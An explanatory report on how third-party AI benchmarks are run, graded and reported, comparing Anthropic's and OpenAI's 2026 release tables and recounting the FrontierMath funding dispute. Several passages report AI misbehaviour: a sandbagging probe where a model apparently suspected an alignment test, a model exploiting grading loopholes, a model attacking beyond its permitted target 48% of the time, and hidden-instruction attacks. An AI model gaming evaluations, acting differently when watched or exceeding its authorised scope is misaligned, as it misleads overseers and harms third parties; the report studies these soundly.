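# Third-Party Capability Benchmarks in Frontier AI Releases, and How Independent They Are

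## What a third-party benchmark is, and the steps between a test and a published score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, used mainly to compare AI models. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a model, it usually publishes a table of the model's benchmark scores alongside those of older models and competitors. Many of the tests in these tables are third-party benchmarks, meaning that they were written by someone other than the developer of the model being tested. A common example is GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

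"Third-party" refers only to who wrote the benchmark. A developer can run an outside test on its own model, grade the answers and publish the result, and the score will still appear under the test's name.

### From one coding task to a percentage

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, uses a login bug as its example of a test task. Anyone who leaves the password field empty gets in, and the model has to repair the code from a description of the fault. A language model on its own only produces text, so the tester runs it inside software called a harness, which lets it open and edit files and run commands. The harness also sets the model's instructions and its limits on time and effort.

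When the model stops, a grader marks the result. The grader can be a program, a person or another AI model. For the login bug, a program is enough. It tries to log in with an empty password and then with a missing one, and the repair passes only if the page refuses both attempts. The model's own claim of success doesn't count. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that says "Your flight has been booked" when the database may hold no reservation. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real faults from Python projects, also requires that the repair not break anything that worked before.

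Models give different answers on different occasions, so testers often set each task several times. The usual score is the average success rate over all the tasks:

score = (1/N) × (c₁/n₁ + c₂/n₂ + … + c_N/n_N)

Here N is the number of tasks, n₁ is the number of attempts at the first task, and c₁ is the number of those that passed. A model that repairs the login bug in three out of four attempts earns 0.75 for that task. If its average over all 500 tasks is 0.62, the published score is 62%.

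Other counting rules are equally legitimate and give very different numbers. If a model succeeds at a task 75% of the time, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. Engineers write these measures as pass@3 and pass^3. Pass@3 suits a tool whose user can discard failed attempts, and pass^3 suits a customer service agent that has to be right every time.

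The harness also affects scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects their results, reports that changing the harness alone moves SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Scores on simple question-and-answer tests vary less. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and settings for one open model on GPQA-Diamond, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Chance could explain that spread, since the test has only 198 questions.

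Elicitation is testers' term for the effort to get a model's best performance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British government test of hacking ability in which raising the limit on how much text the model could process and produce from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so a score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do.

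### From a score to a release decision

Developers report their results in a system card, which they publish with the model and which also gives their judgement of its risks. They usually base that judgement on a safety framework, their written policy on which dangerous capabilities require which protections. The framework sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add protections.

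*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes the usual procedure. The company's own staff first test whether the model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to substantially help someone build a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds protections, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody can test weapon-building directly, so the staff have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the model's score on questions about pathogens. The Forum warns that such questions may "merely reflect general microbiology knowledge".

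All of this concerns capability, or what a model can do. A test of behaviour, or propensity evaluation, measures how likely a model is to act in a certain way, such as deceiving its user. In the login bug example, a capability test would check whether the model can repair the page, while a test of behaviour would check whether it admits when it has failed.

Carro (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, notes that developers and regulators use capability tests to decide whether a system is safe to deploy. One reason is that a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and a user may find a way round the refusal. OpenAI gave some outside testers versions of GPT-5 both with and without its safety protections, because refusals would otherwise have lowered the score without removing the ability.

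Capability scores are not enough either. A model with wide access to a company's computers can do damage without any malicious user if it tends to lie or ignore instructions. Capability scores also depend on the model making an honest effort. Researchers call deliberate underperformance in a test sandbagging. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looked for it in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by telling the model, in effect, that high marks might lead the company to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. According to OpenAI, the model still answered almost everything correctly, but its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of these samples, against none in the comparison samples. The good result may therefore partly reflect the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

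Methods for testing propensity, or how a model tends to behave, are less settled. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten governments, excludes propensity from its 2026 guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. OpenAI's playbook leaves open how third parties should test it. Outsiders test it anyway, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that outside assessments in late 2025 dealt mainly with capability but increasingly with propensity.

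### Four meanings of "third-party evaluation"

People use the phrase for at least four different arrangements.

A developer may run an outsider's test on its own model. In such an in-house run, the test is independent, but the developer produces the score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical trouble. The omission could not matter much, since a model that solved 70% of the 477 would score between about 67% and 71% on the full set, but the decision was OpenAI's. In-house scores can still be accurate. Epoch AI also found that developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond match those from independent runs. That is reassuring about developers' honesty, but GPQA-Diamond is a simple test with few settings to choose, and scores on coding tests may not match as well.

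The maker of a test may run it instead. The US standards agency NIST has begun a voluntary programme of this kind, in which it supplies the measures, the scoring and "blind" data that developers are not meant to train on (Wilson, 2026). Epoch AI does something close to this when it runs tests that other people wrote, using the same settings for every model. If a model is already on public sale, a tester can buy access without anyone's permission. The word "independent" fits this arrangement best, but it fits less well if the developer has paid for the test or seen the questions, which was the issue in the dispute over OpenAI's funding of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

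Some outside groups test a model before release at the developer's invitation. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, does this kind of testing, most recently on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls such work "independent evaluations", which is a fair description of the methods, because the outside teams use their own. But OpenAI decides who gets access and to which version of the model. It offers to pay every assessor, although some decline and no payment depends on the findings. Assessors can reach their own conclusions, but OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

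An audit instead examines the company's claims and practices. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor might check whether the company ran the tests as described in its system card, or whether it left out a bad result. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that full auditing did not yet exist, though they counted a few reviews as early examples at the lowest of their proposed levels of assurance. An audit is independent only if the auditor can displease the company without serious consequences for itself. They therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry.

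### Seven questions about control

A benchmark is independent if no one with a stake in the result controls it. Several parties handle a score before it is published, and any of them could have both a stake and some control. A reader can identify which ones do by asking seven questions.

1. Who pays for the test? A funder can influence which abilities get tested at all, and may ask for something in return, such as early sight of the questions.
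2. Who writes it? The author picks the tasks and the scoring rule, and so decides what success means.
3. Who holds the questions? If test questions or answers get into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may remember answers that it could not have worked out. This can happen by accident.
4. Who runs it? Whoever does so chooses the harness, the budget and the number of attempts.
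5. Who grades it? METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, first got a figure of roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Its reviewers then found that the model had gained some of its successes by exploiting loopholes, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.
6. Who interprets the score? Somebody has to say whether 62% is impressive, or dangerous.
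7. Who publishes it? That person or company can also delay the result, shorten it or leave it out.

The answers for a single score often differ. Suppose a university group, with a grant from a charity, writes 400 repair tasks like the login bug. It publishes 300 and keeps 100 as a held-out set to check later scores on the public ones. A company called Alder downloads the 300 and tests its new model. With one attempt per task, the model solves 186, or 62%. When it gets five attempts per task and any success counts, it solves 234, or 78%. Alder puts the 78% in its launch announcement. Its safety framework sets the threshold for dangerous hacking ability at 70% on this test, so in its system card Alder uses the 62% and concludes that the model needs no extra protection.

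Both numbers are true. The test's funding, writing and grading were independent of Alder. The university's programs did the grading, marking every repair. But Alder ran the test, chose which number to use for which purpose, and published both.

After the launch, the university group buys access to the model and runs the 100 held-out tasks, with one attempt at each. The model solves 55. The seven-point gap might mean that the public tasks had leaked into the model's training data, or that the group's harness was worse than Alder's. It might also be luck, since the standard error of the difference is about six points with samples of this size. The group controlled every step of this second test, but it can't tell which explanation is right without information that only Alder has.

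Alder could have invited the group to run the test before the launch, paid its costs and kept a right to approve anything it published. The group would then have run and graded the test, but Alder would have funded it and controlled publication. If the group had found a better harness that raised the one-attempt score above Alder's own threshold of 70%, it could have published that result only with Alder's consent.

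## Which outside tests developers report at release, and why

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks some requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser blocks and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's 212-page *System Card* (2026) for the pair gives scores on several dozen tests. For most of them, a reader can work out who wrote the test, who ran it, and who or what marked the answers.

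### One system card, test by test

The table covers nine of the card's main tests. Among the organisations in it, the Center for AI Safety is a research non-profit, Scale AI sells training data and tests, and Artificial Analysis is a firm that tests and ranks models. The ARC Prize Foundation maintains a set of grid puzzles, Cursor sells an AI code editor, and Proximal writes tests of very long engineering jobs. The scores are Fable 5.1's, except on the virology test, which Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1.

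| Test | Task | Written by | Run by | Marked by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Repair faults that cut across several files of real software | Outside researchers | Anthropic | Automated tests | 81.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do 66 scientific and engineering jobs by typing commands | Outside researchers | Anthropic | Automated tests | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer 2,500 specialist questions | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.0% with tools |
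| HealthBench Professional | Reply to 525 clinical conversations | OpenAI | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answer virology questions that include images | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | Anthropic | Answer key | 58% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Find the rule behind a grid puzzle from about three examples | ARC Prize Foundation | ARC Prize Foundation | ARC Prize Foundation | 90% |
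| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce documents, slides and spreadsheets from 44 occupations | Artificial Analysis, with OpenAI's tasks | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis | 1853 |
| CursorBench 3.2.0 | Do coding tasks typical of Cursor's users | Cursor | Cursor | Cursor | 73.4% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Finish 34 engineering projects, often taking close to 20 hours each | Proximal | Proximal | Proximal | 0.57 out of 1 |

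The GDPval-AA figure is a rating like a chess player's, which goes up when the model's work wins a blind comparison with another model's.

Anthropic ran five of these nine tests and outsiders ran four, but outsiders ran a smaller share of the tests in the card as a whole. Its chapter on general ability has 26 benchmarks, counting variants of a test as one and leaving out a group of life sciences tests. People outside Anthropic wrote all 26 and ran six of them: the four at the bottom of the table, a second office-work test from Artificial Analysis called AA-Briefcase, and AutomationBench, whose score comes from the leaderboard of its maker, the workflow software company Zapier. For a seventh, the Legal Agent Benchmark, written by the legal AI company Harvey, Anthropic ran 1,235 public tasks and Artificial Analysis ran a held-out set of 120. For the other 19, Anthropic either describes its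 own run or names no one else who ran the test, and it says in general terms that it ran most of its evaluations in-house.

The tests counted as "written outside" also include some mixed cases. OpenAI, a direct competitor, wrote HealthBench and the tasks behind GDPval-AA. Before using CritPt, a physics test of 71 problems, Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the problem statements.

Outsiders ran some of the other tests, but Anthropic ran all nine automated tests of dangerous capabilities, five in biology and four in cybersecurity. Outsiders wrote or helped develop eight of the nine. They also did some of the grading. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, graded the model's RNA designs with the rubric it uses for human candidates.

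Other outsiders tested the model directly. METR spent ten business days with it before release and gave it three tests of AI research skill. Contractors tried to get around Fable 5.1's blocks on hacking, and one of them, Trajectory Labs, sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours. These exercises measured different things from the nine automated tests, so they don't replicate any of them.

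METR reports that Anthropic gave it the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic therefore selected which of its test results to publish in the card.

Anthropic says that its scores for rival models generally come from the other developers' publications or from public leaderboards, though it ran some tests itself. Its summary table has 14 rows and includes one rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a score in eight of them. On SWE-bench Pro, the table compares Anthropic's own run of Fable 5.1, at 81.2%, with somebody else's run of GPT-5.6 Sol, at 64.6%. Differences in set-up probably don't explain all of that gap of nearly 17 points, but they may explain much smaller gaps in the same table.

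### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI published its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, later that month, with a results table of 40 rows. It shares twelve tests with Anthropic's card, again counting variants of a test as one. Their other tests differ a good deal, and the table gives the main examples.

| Field | Both companies | Only Anthropic | Only OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, FrontierCode | SWE-bench, FrontierSWE, CursorBench, ProgramBench | Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index |
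| Science and mathematics | Terminal-Bench-Science, Humanity's Last Exam | CritPt, ArXivMath | FrontierMath, GPQA-Diamond |
| Office and computer work | OSWorld 2.0, AutomationBench, BenchCAD | GDPval-AA, AA-Briefcase, Legal Agent Benchmark, OfficeQA, Toolathlon | Agents' Last Exam, ScreenSpot-Pro |
| Health | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench | None |
| Hacking | ExploitBench, ExploitGym | OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 (both Anthropic's own tests) | SRE-Bench, SEC-Bench Pro, ExploitBench June–August 2026 (the last is OpenAI's own test) |
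| Puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | None | ARC-AGI-3 |

Some of the gaps have ordinary explanations. Anthropic had no ARC-AGI-3 result in time for its release. GPQA-Diamond no longer separates the leading models, since all six in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0%.

OpenAI's omission of SWE-bench, FrontierSWE and GDPval-AA looks more suspicious, because its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had trailed badly on all three. It scored 0.32 on FrontierSWE against Fable 5.1's 0.57, and was 142 rating points behind on GDPval-AA, which uses OpenAI's own tasks. OpenAI kept Terminal-Bench-Science, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 22.4%, but the new model took the lead there with 64.6%, so keeping it doesn't show that OpenAI is willing to report unfavourable results.

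Better evidence in OpenAI's favor is that it published results where it lost. In five of the table's 40 rows, at least one Claude model beats Astra. Astra scores 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 65.0% for Fable 5.1, and is behind all three Claude models in the table on Artificial Analysis's overall index. Anthropic left out FrontierMath, but a bad score can't be the reason, because OpenAI's table has Fable 5.1 beating GPT-5.6 Sol on that test by 87.8% to 83.0%.

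The selection also changes quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, its claims now included results on the Vals Science Index, LifeVal, a new version of FrontierCode and Artificial Analysis's version of the Harvey legal test, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). In September, Anthropic had reported results on the legal test but OpenAI had not.

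Release announcements are sales documents, and system cards sort tests differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that OpenAI uses to judge whether a model has reached a danger threshold from "additional informational assessments", so a test can appear in the card without affecting that judgment.

Other developers barely feature in either company's main table. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has a score in eight of OpenAI's 40 rows, Anthropic's summary has no Google model, and neither has a column for Meta or xAI. Readers who want a wider comparison need an outside evaluator. On the day GPT-6.2 came out, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed it behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It also showed that Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, had at least one model that no other model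 beat on both score and cost. These rankings are based partly on familiar tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, and Artificial Analysis' own versions of AutomationBench and FrontierCode.

### Why companies use tests they did not write

The main reason developers report outside tests is to compare their models with rivals. Every row in Anthropic's summary table is an outside test. In OpenAI's table, 13 of the 40 rows have no score for any rival, and OpenAI wrote or adapted at least nine of those 13 tests. For three of the 13, all in biology and chemistry, OpenAI explains the missing scores by saying that the Fable models refuse most of the questions.

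A shared test also spares a company from testing its competitors' models, because it can reuse the scores they publish. OpenAI's table lists Fable 5.1 at 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 67.4% on DeepSWE. These are the scores Anthropic reported, and they came from Anthropic's own runs rather than an outsider's.

The ranking in such comparisons can depend on who runs the test, though, as it did on HealthBench Professional. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with a Claude model as grader and got 62.1%, while OpenAI ran it with one of its own models as grader and got 58.1%. OpenAI measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5%, so each company's figure for Fable 5.1 puts its own model ahead. The choice of rival can also matter. OpenAI's 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 beats Fable 5.1 but not Mythos 5.1, for which Anthropic reported 60.9%. Most customers can't use Mythos, which is a fair reason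 to compare with Fable instead, but on ExploitGym OpenAI used the Mythos score in the Fable column and said so in a footnote.

One would expect companies to give credibility as their first reason for reporting outside tests, and that reason is partly convincing. Anthropic points out that Cursor measured the CursorBench scores "independently" and uses the same word for both tests run by Artificial Analysis. It also prints leaderboard scores beside some of its own. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it measured Claude Opus 5 at 52.3%, compared with 51.8% on the public leaderboard. It measured Claude Fable 5 at 42.0%, lower than the leaderboard's 44.5%.

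These checks are useful, but they cover older models. On release day, nobody outside the company had yet confirmed the new model's score on most of the tests. With its resources, Anthropic could have arranged more than six or seven outside runs out of 26 if credibility were the main aim. Most companies seem content with the partial trust they earn by running outside tests in-house. Those results earn some trust because the developer didn't choose the questions and anyone with the public version can repeat the run later.

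Scarce expertise is a strong reason to use outside tests in biology. Anthropic developed its long virology tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, a scientific contractor. With Dyno, data was as scarce as skill. In one of Dyno's tests, the model predicts which of 1,000 altered virus shells will assemble properly. The sequences are unpublished, so the model can't have seen the answers, and only a company with its own laboratory results could have created the test. Dyno's other test, on RNA design, includes results from 57 human participants, gathered since 2018. Anthropic could not have produced that comparison in the weeks before a launch.

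Expertise is a weaker reason to use outside tests for hacking. Academic groups wrote much of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit 869 real software flaws, but staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google collaborated on it. Anthropic built another of its hacking tests alone, and OpenAI wrote a new one for the Astra release. These companies clearly have people who can write exploits, so they use outside hacking tests for other reasons, most likely comparison.

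Neither company mentions cost as a reason for using outside tests, though it must matter when a test offers hundreds of expert-written tasks as a free download. The documents do show that cost, or at least effort, affects which kinds of test a developer runs. Anthropic (2026) explains in the model summaries on its Transparency Hub that it gave its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 only automated biology tests because the model is not at the frontier. Stronger models also go through trials with human experts and participants. Any test, outside or in-house, can also be expensive to run. FrontierSWE has 34 projects with five attempts at each, so at close to 20 hours an attempt, one model needs about 3,400 hours of working time.

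Legal duties better explain why developers use outside evaluators than why they report outside benchmarks. Anthropic engages its external testers under a compliance framework that covers Californian and European rules, but it doesn't link its choice of the Terminal-Bench or Humanity's Last Exam benchmarks to any law.

Developers report outside tests partly for publicity, because a near-perfect score makes a better headline when someone else wrote the test. This motive is easy to see in the announcements. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement cites 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, all outside tests.

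The announcement also quotes praise from people at the ARC Prize Foundation, Epoch AI, Cognition and Harvey, all of which make or maintain tests that OpenAI or Anthropic reports. Cognition wrote FrontierCode, but it was also a customer, and was putting Astra into Devin, its coding agent, on launch day. The maker of an outside test may therefore have its own commercial interest in the models it tests. That doesn't make FrontierCode unfair, and Astra came slightly behind Claude Fable 5 on both versions of it.

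### Why they also write their own

Some tests need material that a company won't share with outsiders. Anthropic's CoBench gives the model the code, logs, documents and staff messages from a past moment in the company's history. The model has to find the root cause of a fault that Anthropic's engineers later solved, and an AI grader compares its answer with the real one. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and it treats Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that the model can't. Outsiders couldn't have written this test, and they can't repeat it or check whether 85% is the right threshold.

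Public tests also become saturated, meaning that scores are too high to tell models apart. Anthropic has dropped CyberGym, an outside hacking test, for this reason. ExploitBench, in which models try to attack the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, came out in 2026, and by September of that year Astra had a perfect score.

OpenAI then wrote its own sequel using 20 serious flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it. OpenAI said it was worried about contamination, and using new flaws reduces that risk. A company that writes its own test can also update it in weeks, without waiting for a university group to do so.

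In-house tests don't stay useful any longer than outside ones. Mythos 5.1 produced working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts on a Firefox test that Anthropic developed with Mozilla, the browser's maker. Anthropic has also stopped running a set of automated tests of AI research skill, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them.

Outside companies often have better access to real work than developers do, which weakens the case for in-house tests as a closer match to real use. Cursor draws its benchmark from its users' coding, Zapier from its customers' workflows, and the search company Perplexity built a research test called DRACO from its users' questions. OpenAI's table includes internal tests of database migration, design and data science, presumably chosen to resemble customers' work. The main advantage of such in-house tests may be that the developer can tailor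 them to its own product.

Developers rely most on their own tests when they measure how models behave. An incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, led OpenAI to build one such test. It checks whether a model stuck on a hard or impossible hacking task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. No public test existed for this failure. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual protections, and Astra never did.

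Anthropic also uses its own test for political even-handedness, with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides and another Claude model as grader. It has published the test, so others can run it. Outside tests of behaviour also exist. In one, written by the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes, attackers hide instructions in material the model has to read. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in 7.1% of cases, compared with 83.2% for its predecessor. Anthropic could publish other developers' results beside its own.

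Developers' models tend to beat their rivals on in-house tests. Four of the eight rows that OpenAI labels as internal include a rival's score, and Astra wins all four. In Anthropic's life sciences section, where its own experts developed many of the tests, Mythos 5.1 beats the OpenAI and Google models on every test for which Anthropic gives their scores. The models may really be better at these tasks. But a developer also tends to write tests for the skills it has been working on, and its staff, unlike a rival's, can study a model's failures on those tests for months before launch. Readers can't distinguish these explanations from the scores alone, and only the developer could supply the training records that might help.

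## Who pays for the tests and who owns them

Hard tests cost money to write, and sometimes a developer pays for tests that will be used on its own models. The best-documented case is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created with OpenAI's money. OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers when it used the test to promote a new model.

### FrontierMath and the launch of o3

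In 2024 the leading models scored over 90% on the standard mathematics tests, and Epoch AI wanted a harder one. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and contributed money and technical expertise. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns all 300. Epoch may test any model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

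*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the test on 8 November 2024 and explained its rules. More than 60 mathematicians worked on the problems, which had to be new and unpublished, with answers that a program could check, such as very large whole numbers. A guess was supposed to succeed less than 1% of the time. Specialists typically needed hours or days for one problem, and none of the six models that Epoch tried solved more than 2% of the problems.

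Readers in November didn't learn who had paid. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's role publicly. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its new model, o3.

At that presentation, on 20 December, OpenAI said that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, when the previous best score was 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the fifth version of Epoch's paper appeared the same day, with a footnote thanking OpenAI for its support. The footnote did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions.

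Those terms came out in January 2025, after a contractor complained on LessWrong, an internet forum. The contributing mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential. The contractor said most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. The contract only partly excuses Epoch. It stopped Epoch from naming OpenAI in public, but Epoch has since acknowledged that it could have told its contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It didn't do so consistently, and many of them didn't know. If they had known, some might have refused to write problems for a developer, or asked for more money.

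### A verbal promise and a held-out set

One of Epoch's two safeguards was OpenAI's verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. Meyer (2025), in *'Manipulative and disgraceful'*, reported that OpenAI had not yet answered when asked whether it had used its access in training o3. The title quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, on how OpenAI had presented the model. Marcus wanted OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch and any direct or indirect use of the problems in training.

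Indirect use is the harder problem, because a company can promise not to train on a test and still use it to choose training methods. It can run the test on dozens of trial models and keep the methods that produce the best scores, without any of the problems entering the training data. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* thought that OpenAI was probably doing this, at least indirectly. There is no public proof, but OpenAI was the only developer that could have done it with the private problems, because no other developer had access to them.

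The other safeguard was a held-out set of 50 problems, for which Epoch would give OpenAI the statements but not the solutions. A determined company could still pay mathematicians to solve them, but the set would catch accidental leaks.

The set was not ready when OpenAI announced o3. Besiroglu wrote about it as though it already existed, while Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score but added that "Epoch can't vouch for it" until it had done its own evaluation. For the first months after the announcement, the public had only OpenAI's own report of the 25.2% score.

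OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch tested it. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the model scored about 10%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several possible reasons why OpenAI's own score was higher. OpenAI may have used a better harness, allowed the model more computing time, or used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch's later private set had 290. Chance isn't a plausible explanation, because the gap is about four times its standard error at these sample sizes.

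ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI confirmed the o3 it sold was a different model from the December preview, and that customers would get less computing time. A smaller model, o3-mini, had a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's.

The 25.2% was most likely a real score for a system that nobody could buy, which makes it poor evidence about the product but not evidence of cheating. Still, the suspicion of cheating was hard to dismiss. If OpenAI used the 180 earlier problems, it had the solutions to all of them, because Epoch withheld solutions only from a later version. Epoch's 10% score couldn't settle the question, because it covered the whole private set and didn't separate the problems OpenAI had answers to from those it didn't.

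### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to publish agreements on both without waiting for complaints. It kept working with OpenAI, which commissioned another 50 research-level problems, called Tier 4.

The terms for Tier 4 were better. Epoch published two of the problems and gave OpenAI 28 with their solutions. It withheld both the questions and the solutions for the other 20, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains. Without the questions, OpenAI could no longer work out the held-out answers.

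In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro, then OpenAI's strongest model, solved 15 of the 48 private problems. It solved 5 (18%) of the 28 that OpenAI had and 10 (50%) of the 20 in the new held-out set, which OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". Memorised answers would have raised the score on the problems OpenAI had, but the model did worse on those.

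The held-out problems are an imperfect test, though. A gap of that size would arise by chance only about three times in a hundred, so the held-out problems were probably easier. If so, a small unfair advantage on the other 28 could have gone unnoticed. A held-out set also can't detect steering, because a company that chooses its training methods by their results on 28 problems will probably do better on 20 similar ones too. Some of that improvement is real mathematical ability, but rivals without the 28 problems don't have the same chance to achieve it.

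### Errors, and a nearly perfect score

FrontierMath also had many errors. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch eventually corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

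Every score published before June 2026 therefore came from a faulty test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board on the corrected version, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. Comparisons between models held up better than claims about what share of hard mathematics a model could do. Private ownership may have delayed the discovery of the mistakes, because few people outside Epoch and OpenAI could see most of the questions.

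Ownership is also a likely reason Anthropic's September system card doesn't include FrontierMath. Anthropic can't run the private problems itself because a competitor owns them. Its models did well on them anyway, and Claude Fable 5 led when the corrected version came out, with 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on Tier 4.

Three months later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4. The corrected tier has 41 private problems, so that score corresponds to solving 40 of them. No model had scored above 2% on the test in November 2024, but by September 2026 it was close to useless for ranking the best models.

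The other models' scores in the launch table were less stable. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared copies of the page saved at different times. In one row, Fable 5.1 had 87.8% at 2:23 p.m. on launch day, 78% by 5:17 p.m. and 83% the next day. OpenAI's older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 83% to 80.5% and back, so Fable 5.1 was ahead in the first copy, behind in the second and tied in the third. Each score matches a whole number of problems out of 41, so the row was almost certainly FrontierMath Tier 4.

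The corrections don't show a consistent bias, since OpenAI's own older model also lost points for a time. But Anthropic could not check them by rerunning the test. Only Epoch had both all the problems and the right to publish results on them.

### Two later tests with different owners

Epoch AI changed the funding and ownership arrangements for its next mathematics tests, a collection called Open Problems. Its *FrontierMath* page for the collection lists problems that nobody had solved when Epoch chose them, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences supported the project, and Epoch is the sole owner. Epoch sells access to the checking programs to fund more problems. Its main cost is paying mathematicians to write the problems and the programs.

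Any company can buy access, though so far only OpenAI has. Access lets OpenAI test as many attempts as it likes without asking Epoch to mark them. Competitors can buy this valuable advantage too, which was impossible with the original FrontierMath.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test of 68 unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for their importance and difficulty. Models have to write proofs that a computer can check. All the problems and the testing code are public. There were no answers to leak into training data when the test appeared, but answers will leak as people solve the problems.

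Epoch published the first results on 1 September, two days before OpenAI launched Astra. Epoch had tested an early copy, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved none. Epoch then gave only Astra extra attempts with larger budgets, and it eventually solved five. Epoch reported these results separately and repeated that they were not a benchmark score.

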